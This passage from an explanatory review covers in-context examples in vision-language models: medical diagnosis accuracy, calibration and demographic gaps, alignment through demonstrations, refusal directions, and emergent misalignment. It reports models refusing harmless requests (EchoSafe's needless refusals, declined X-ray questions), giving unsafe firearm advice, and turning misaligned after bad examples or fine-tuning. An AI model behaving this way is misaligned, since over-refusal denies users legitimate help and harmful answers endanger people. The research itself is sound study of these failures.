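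In the multiple-choice version, the options come from the answers in the examples, so the prompt lists the possible answers even when the examples are left out. Adding the examples helped only three models in this version and hurt eleven. Much of the gain on free-text questions may therefore have come from learning which answers were possible.

Adding one irrelevant example lowered the average score of nine open models from 24.9% to 22.7%. An irrelevant example from the same specialty lowered it to 22.6%, a relative loss of 9.5%. These losses are small compared with the uncertainty in each model's score, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved in both cases.

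Order had a much larger effect. On the 69 problems where at least one example had the same answer as the query, accuracy was up to 71 points higher when such an example came last and up to 47 points lower when it came first. Rabow and colleagues describe this as a benefit of putting the most relevant example last, but a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis can't choose an example that shares it. The result is better read as a warning that some models copy the diagnosis from the last example.

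### Newer models and rare anatomy

Better examples can still raise scores. *MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) selects demonstrations that match the query's type of scan and part of the body. On open-ended questions from three medical datasets, its method scored 11 to 14 points above the strongest zero-shot baseline. On one of them, VQA-RAD, it reached 71% of a fine-tuned model's performance. Since the baseline had no examples, part of the gain may again come from the style of the answers.

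Unusual anatomy is harder for models to interpret because it contradicts what they have learned to expect. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 85 typical and 85 atypical images. Each prompt contained one typical and one atypical example of the same question, yet the models remained less accurate on atypical images. The Princeton study of training priors found large gains in some models with a similar mixture, but it used 16 demonstrations, so two may be too few.

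Written descriptions are a poor substitute for example images. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* reports that short descriptions of bladder tumours had little effect on most models. The descriptions slightly reduced false alarms, but the models also missed more cancers. The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose accuracy rose from 41% to 46%.

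### When confidence can be trusted

A doctor might accept a model's confident answers and check the others, which is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 points. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, those have no calibration error. The expected calibration error averages over sets of answers with similar confidence:

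`ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|`

Here n_b is the number of answers in set b and N is the total. The example gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points.

This average can hide differences between patients. Suppose the 100 answers with 90% confidence concerned 50 men and 50 women, and the model was right about 40 of the men and 30 of the women. It was then overconfident by 10 points for men and 30 for women, a gap of 20 points.

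In *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, Shen, Szeto and colleagues measured such gaps in GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt contained four randomly chosen patients as demonstrations and stated the new patient's sex or age. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Each arrow points from the original result to the result with their correction, CALIN.

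| Task | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma in eye images | 78.3 → 78.6 | 19.1 → 6.0 | 4.8 → 1.5 | 19.4 → 9.5 |
| Skin cancer | 74.8 → 74.8 | 23.7 → 2.7 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 30.3 → 3.1 |
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | 66.4 → 68.6 | 28.1 → 17.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 23.3 → 1.6 |

The original confidence scores were poorly calibrated overall, and the calibration error differed much more by age than by sex. But all the prompts contained demonstrations, so the results don't show whether demonstrations improved or worsened calibration. The gap between groups also reflects only the sizes of the errors, so a model that was 10 points overconfident for women and 10 points underconfident for men would have a gap of zero.

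CALIN needs no extra labelled data. It keeps the demonstrations but asks about an "arbitrary" eye without showing one. With no image to judge, any preference for "yes" or "no" counts as bias. CALIN divides the probabilities for a real patient by these no-image probabilities, then applies softmax:

`(p'_no, p'_yes) = softmax(p_no / b_no, p_yes / b_yes)`

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "no" and 0.2 to "yes" without an image, and 0.6 and 0.4 with a real patient's image. Dividing the probabilities with the image by those without it gives 0.75 for "no" and 2 for "yes". Softmax turns these into 0.22 and 0.78, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

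CALIN repeats this for each group, for example by asking about an arbitrary eye of a man. Since these estimates can be unstable, the final correction lies between the general one and the group's own. On skin cancer, the calibration error was 22.6 points with the general correction alone, 14.1 with the group correction alone, and 2.7 with the combination. It is surprising that a compromise did so much better than either correction alone, and Shen and colleagues made this comparison on only one dataset.

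Treating an even split as neutral is also questionable. Glaucoma is more common in older people, so a model that assigns it a higher probability in an older patient before processing the eye image may be using correct medical knowledge, but CALIN would treat that as bias.

Large models can also be overconfident, even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* covers six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 58 images of breast tissue. When the models saw only an outline of the cell nuclei, their accuracy fell from 69.4% to 49.6%, which is worse than always answering "benign". Their average confidence was still 67.6%.

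### Differences between groups of patients

In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without examples. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on skin lesions from people with light or dark skin, and on chest X-rays from men and women. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left out most of its X-ray results because it declined to answer so often.

The models learned the rate of disease from the prompt, predicting cancer more often when more of the examples were labelled "malignant". They also learned separate rates for separate groups. If malignant labels were more common among the dark-skinned examples, most models predicted cancer more often in dark-skinned patients. This changed the difference in predictions between groups by up to 30 points on skin lesions and by about 10 on X-rays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a model can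 recognise the group, since the models identified skin tone much more accurately than sex on X-rays.

Prompts whose examples had the same rate of cancer for light and dark skin did not make the models' predictions equal. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted cancer about equally often for both. With balanced examples, it predicted cancer about 10 points more often for dark skin. Gemini's predictions differed by around 20 points without examples, and balanced examples reduced this difference a little. On X-rays, neither model developed much of a difference between the sexes.

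Examples also made GPT-4o's predictions more accurate for dark skin and less accurate for light skin, as measured by F1. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both equally, so choosing more representative patients would not have prevented it. However, the test set had 104 images, with only about 13 malignant lesions in each group, so a few lesions could change the result considerably.

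Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, tried to reduce such differences by changing how the examples are chosen. Their method, FADS, first finds clusters of similar patients in which the groups and diagnoses are evenly mixed. It then takes equal numbers of patients from each combination of group and diagnosis, such as two women with glaucoma and two without, giving priority to those most similar to the query. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on glaucoma. Each gap is the accuracy for the best-served group minus the accuracy for the worst-served group.

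| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Gap by gender | Gap by race | Gap by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Eight random | 65.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Eight most similar | 65.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| Eight from different clusters | 64.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Eight chosen by FADS | 66.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Examples hardly changed accuracy, but every method of choosing them reduced the gaps by gender and race. FADS had the smallest gap by ethnicity but the largest by race among the methods with examples. Its exact effect is uncertain, because elsewhere in the study the row for FADS with eight examples contains the same accuracy and gaps listed here for the method that picks the most similar examples.

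Li and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples cause the unfairness, based on a correlation of 0.67 between imbalance and accuracy gaps. Their results by race don't fit this well. Of the three standard methods, choosing examples from different clusters gave the most racially unbalanced examples and the smallest racial gap. Balancing all the attributes at once is also difficult. A version of FADS that balanced gender and race perfectly left ethnicity slightly more unbalanced than random selection did.

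### Testing a system before use

A hospital would first need to test the model with and without examples, and compare it with a specialised classifier, using images from its own scanners. The test patients must not appear among the stored examples, since two images from one patient can look alike for reasons unrelated to the disease. The hospital would also need to count refusals. Ferber and colleagues got GPT-4V to cooperate by telling it that its answers would not affect real patients, but a hospital could not honestly tell it that.

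The proportion of diseased samples in the test should match the clinic's usual proportion. In PatchCamelyon, half the test patches contained cancer. If only 20 of 1,000 patches did, GPT-4V at its best rates would find about 19 of them but also flag 196 healthy patches. Only about 9% of the flagged patches would then contain cancer.

Xu and colleagues recommend matching the share of positive labels in the prompt to the real rate, both overall and within each group. This is hardly possible for rare diseases. If 2% of cases are cancer, two thirds of prompts with 20 randomly chosen examples would contain no cancer. A hospital would have to include a higher share of cancers in the prompt than it normally sees, then use local cases to decide how confident the model must be before it flags a cancer.

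The hospital should also check accuracy and calibration separately for each group, which takes far more cases than most of these studies had. If a model finds about 90% of cancers, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 cancers per group. The hospital should then repeat the test with the same examples in a different order. If many diagnoses change, the model's confidence in any one of them is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

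## Examples that teach good and bad conduct

Besides showing a model how to label a medical image, examples in a prompt can show it how to treat the person who is asking, for instance by answering fully and politely, or by declining a harmful request and explaining why. Shukor and colleagues found that demonstrations only slightly improved instruction following in early VLMs. Text-only language models provide more evidence.

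### Three examples in place of alignment training

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text, so it may repeat a question or add new ones instead of answering. Developers usually turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, often followed by training on human preferences. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to get the same result with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives three fixed questions with carefully written answers, 1,011 tokens in all.

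The answers open in an engaging tone, list their points where that suits the question, and end with a summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to hurt a friend who stole money. The answer explains what is wrong with the idea, comforts the user, and suggests better ways to deal with the problem.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 harmful ones for safety. All ratings run from 1 to 5.

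| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned by its developer | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
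| Mistral-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned by its developer | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |

Retrieving examples similar to each query made Llama-2-7B much more helpful but hardly safer. The eight-example version of URIAL, which adds a second example about safety, brought Llama-2-7B's safety rating close to the tuned model's but slightly lowered its other ratings.

### Conduct the model has already learned

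Lin and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining on text, and alignment training mainly teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a few examples of that style could be enough.

To test the hypothesis, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write answers to 1,000 instructions. At each position t, they gave the base model the same question q and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token, o_t:

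`rank of o_t in P_base(· | q, o_1, ..., o_(t−1))`

For Llama-2-7B, the base model's first choice matched the aligned model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time. The differences mostly involved words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which set the tone of an answer or begin a refusal.

This is good evidence that base models can write such answers, but it understates how much tuning changes their behaviour, because a few tokens can determine whether a model refuses or complies. Suppose the tuned model starts its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot". The base model will probably continue the refusal in much the same way, so most of the later tokens count as unchanged. Without those opening words, the base model might have complied, as its safety rating of 1.57 suggests.

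*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) extended the comparison of URIAL and tuning to more models. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. In all nine pairs, the base model with URIAL scored lower on average than its tuned counterpart. The gap ranged from 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B to 2.49 for GPT-4.

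Much of the gap between base and tuned models came from follow-up questions. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned version scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples contain only one exchange each, so they don't show how to continue a conversation. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73.

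They also found that part of URIAL's success comes from the decoding settings. With settings that always choose the most probable token and penalise repetition, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.52 on first questions without examples and 6.99 with URIAL. This supports the view that the conduct was already in the base model, but it also means the examples did less to bring it out than it seemed.

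Adding good examples from another dataset to the prompt raised scores until there were between 10 and 30 examples, when scores levelled off. We would expect this if examples mainly help a model recognise which style is wanted, because more examples would then add little. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the same data worked as well as putting the examples in the prompt up to about 50 examples, and scores kept improving beyond that. Llama-3.1-8B, however, needed fine-tuning on 2,000 to 4,000 examples to do as well on first questions as it did with 20 to 30 examples in the prompt.

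Recognising a style is only part of how the examples work, because their answers also have to fit their questions. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on first questions when Zhao and colleagues changed the examples. The six-example prompt adds three examples chosen for their effect on MT-Bench scores, so its best score is probably a little inflated.

| Content of the examples | Three examples | Six examples |
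|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to another question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Answers taken from a different kind of task | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Questions with the right answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone produced almost the full benefit, so the model must have been copying their style. But mismatched answers were worse than no examples, perhaps because they showed the model that an answer need not address the question. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification, where even a wrong label belongs to the small set of possible answers, but an answer to a different question is useless to the person who asked.

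### One refusal among the examples

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that make an example useful. For each candidate example c, they measured how much adding it to the prompt changed a base model's ratings on a set Q of 50 validation questions:

`impact(c) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [rating(q, c) − rating(q)]`

Hua and colleagues calculated this separately for the six qualities that Lin and colleagues used. The candidates came from a dataset of ordinary conversations and one about harmful requests. Hua and colleagues then took the 20 best of each kind and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in different styles.

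For ordinary examples, a long answer with a friendly tone and a clear introduction, list and summary worked best. This style raised their average impact from 0.18 to 1.02, but their impact on safety stayed close to zero. For examples about harmful requests, the same style lowered the impact on safety from 1.93 to 0.31, while refusing first and then offering useful information raised it to 2.19.

The next table compares URIAL with two sets of three rewritten examples. GPT-4o gave these ratings, so they aren't comparable with Lin and colleagues' ratings. Each cell gives the safety rating, followed by the average rating across all six qualities.

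| Examples | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 4.42, 4.15 | 4.89, 4.50 | 2.70, 3.51 |
| Three ordinary | 2.81, 3.95 | 4.13, 4.55 | 1.79, 3.41 |
| Two ordinary and one refusal | 4.45, 4.16 | 4.89, 4.60 | 2.69, 3.48 |

The rewriting made little difference overall. The mixed set's average rating was at most 0.10 points higher than URIAL's, and it was slightly lower on OLMo-7B. Replacing one of the three ordinary examples with a refusal had a much larger effect, raising the safety rating by 0.76 to 1.64 points. A written instruction was a poor substitute for examples, since Llama-2-7B's safety rating was only 2.24 with URIAL's description of a good assistant and no examples.

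Models evidently don't infer from helpful answers alone that they should also refuse harmful requests, so the prompt has to include examples of refusals too. All these ratings come from other language models. The safety tests consist of clearly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about how the models treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Refusal learned from text

VLMs also get most of their ability to refuse from text. As D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) explain in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, harmful requests that involve images are harder to collect than harmful text. Developers therefore typically build a VLM on a language model that already refuses harmful requests and add little safety training with images.

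To find out whether this ability carries over, D'Incà and colleagues first located it with text alone. In each layer, they averaged the model's internal vectors for harmful requests that it refused and for harmless ones that it answered, then took the difference:

`d = μ_refused − μ_answered`

The direction d was learned entirely from text, and a model is more likely to refuse when its vectors point further along d. When researchers strengthened the component along d while three recent VLMs were captioning images, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones in most layers, so d also responds to danger in images.

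Strengthening the direction in one layer of Gemma 3 4B also made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. D'Incà and colleagues found that any image shifted the model's vectors towards refusal, regardless of what it showed. They estimated this shift from randomly coloured images and subtracted it, which made safe and unsafe images easier to tell apart.

Without such help, a VLM may miss a danger that appears only in the image. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harmful intent, but to only 53.3% when the image did. In related cases, the text and image are each safe alone but dangerous together.

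The researchers read 200 of the model's unsafe responses. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to recognize the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous content without raising any concern, so better image recognition would not solve most of these failures. In one case, the user asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item". The model identified the item as a firearm but still gave general advice.

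Xiao and colleagues suspect that dangerous parts of an image get too little attention. In the layers most closely tied to refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful image regions received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. These figures are hard to compare because a short request has far fewer tokens than an image. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a ten-word request would get 10%, while ten harmful tokens in a 300-token image would get about 3%.

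An intervention gives stronger evidence that the model has a working response to danger that images often fail to trigger. The researchers took the difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful text, which it refused, and for dangerous images, which it didn't. Adding this difference while the model processed dangerous images made refusal more likely. In some layers, the effect was much larger for dangerous images than for harmless ones.

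### Lessons from past cases

A prompt could supply the missing trigger. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory*, describe a method called EchoSafe that lets a VLM write reminders for itself. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. **Compare**: CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors and joins them into one.
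2. **Retrieve**: a program finds the three stored lessons whose original requests were most similar.
3. **Answer**: the VLM answers with these lessons in its prompt.
4. **Reflect**: the VLM reviews the image, the request and its own answer, then writes a general lesson of at most 50 words.
5. **Store**: the program saves the lesson with the vector from the first step.

The memory starts empty, and nobody tells the VLM whether its answers were right. One lesson might be to avoid suggesting running or jumping indoors, because someone could get hurt. If a request was harmless, the lesson should help the VLM recognise similar requests as harmless.

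The model has to infer the rule from demonstrations. A lesson states the rule in words, without a picture, so the model only has to decide whether the rule applies.

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, MM-SafetyBench++, that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that differs as little as possible. For example, one request asks how to evade taxes without getting caught, and its partner asks how to pay less tax legally. If R is the percentage of harmful requests refused and A is the percentage of harmless requests answered, the main score is their harmonic mean:

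`score = 2RA / (R + A)`

A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. EchoSafe raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across six categories of harm from about 34 to 87.9.

The next table shows both sides of this result and results on MSSBench, an existing benchmark in which the situation determines whether a request is safe. AdaShield is an earlier defence that tells the model to examine the image and request carefully. All scores are percentages of cases handled correctly, and MM-SafetyBench++ scores are averages over the six categories.

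| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench++: harmful | Harmless | MSSBench, chat: unsafe | Safe | MSSBench, embodied tasks: unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 21 | 100 | 14 | 97 | 1 | 100 |
| With AdaShield | 76 | 69 | 92 | 18 | 78 | 49 |
| With EchoSafe | 84 | 93 | 82 | 66 | 92 | 39 |

On Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, EchoSafe made the model refuse four times as many harmful requests and only about 7% of harmless ones. On MSSBench, the model was wrong about safe requests far more often, treating about a third of safe chat requests as unsafe, and more than 60% of safe embodied tasks, which involve acting in a physical setting. Its average on embodied tasks was 65.4%, while a model that refused everything would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues say the method preserves general helpfulness, and its scores on ordinary question-answering benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks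 contain few requests that a cautious model might refuse.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on choosing relevant lessons. With lessons picked at random, the score on MM-SafetyBench++ was still 80.8, so relevance accounts for only about 7 of the 54 points gained. In two categories of a version of the test with text in the images, one lesson did almost as well as ten. The lessons may work partly as a general reminder to think about safety. They also put words about danger into the prompt, and words are the most reliable trigger for refusal in VLMs. That could explain both why the method works and why it causes needless refusals.

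Zhang and colleagues also tried storing the requests and the model's answers instead of lessons, which is closer to demonstrations. The score fell to 76.9. This doesn't show that lessons are better than good demonstrations, because the model wrote the stored answers and nobody corrected them. A fairer comparison would use answers that a person had checked, including some to harmless requests.

Unchecked lessons could also pass on mistakes. A separate safety model classified about 97% of the lessons as safe, but a safe lesson can still be too strict. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless request and then writes a lesson that justifies the refusal, it may refuse similar requests later.

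### When bad conduct spreads

If a few good examples can improve a model's behavior, bad ones might worsen it. Harmful examples can also weaken a model's refusals, a risk that Hua and colleagues mention but don't measure.

Bad conduct in one area can also spread to others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in language models fine-tuned on code with security flaws. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that bad examples in a prompt can have a similar effect on text models. The examples covered one narrow area, but the models gave misaligned answers outside it too.

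Researchers disagree about why bad conduct spreads. One account is that the model takes on a malicious persona. Training text contains many characters, and the simplest explanation for a run of harmful answers may be that a harmful character wrote them. Such a character would also behave badly on other subjects. Researchers have found internal features linked to such personas and used them to increase or reduce misaligned behaviour, which supports this account.

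Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that bad conduct spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they compared the model's internal vector for a new prompt with the average vector for the training prompts, both taken before the harmful training:

`distance = 1 − cos(h_prompt, h_average)`

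They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which gave 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then asked each model up to 822 questions that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and GPT-5.4 rated how evil the answers were. Answers were less evil at greater distances, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the same models before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

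The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. They reported the layer with the best result, although they also found the pattern in many other layers. In three of the four datasets, open-ended questions lay closer to the training data. These questions also give a model more freedom to answer badly, which could also explain the correlation. This doesn't apply to the fourth dataset, insecure code.

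Other results also suggest that the form of the training data matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the share of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the internal directions associated with misalignment were very similar for bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). If a single evil persona were behind all these cases, the directions should have been more similar.

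But these findings don't rule out personas altogether. A model could learn a harmful character that appears mainly when a prompt resembles its training data, and distance would then predict when the character appears. Li and colleagues' best evidence against this is that they found no link between distance and evil answers when prompts directly elicited a persona.

That comparison does not show what bad demonstrations do. They resemble fine-tuning data because they consist of questions and answers, but they are also part of the prompt, like an instruction to play a character. If they work like fine-tuning, their effect should fade as the query becomes less similar to them, but if they work by suggesting a persona, the effect should be about the same for every query.

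The question matters for VLMs because pictures add another way for a query to resemble the demonstrations. Li and colleagues cite a study by Gulati and Raval (2026) that found emergent misalignment after multimodal training, but training results don't show what images in a prompt would do. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model demonstrations with bad advice about one kind of photograph, then asking it about unrelated photographs and asking text-only questions. Repeating the test with written descriptions instead of the demonstration photographs would show whether pictures make bad conduct spread further than words alone do.
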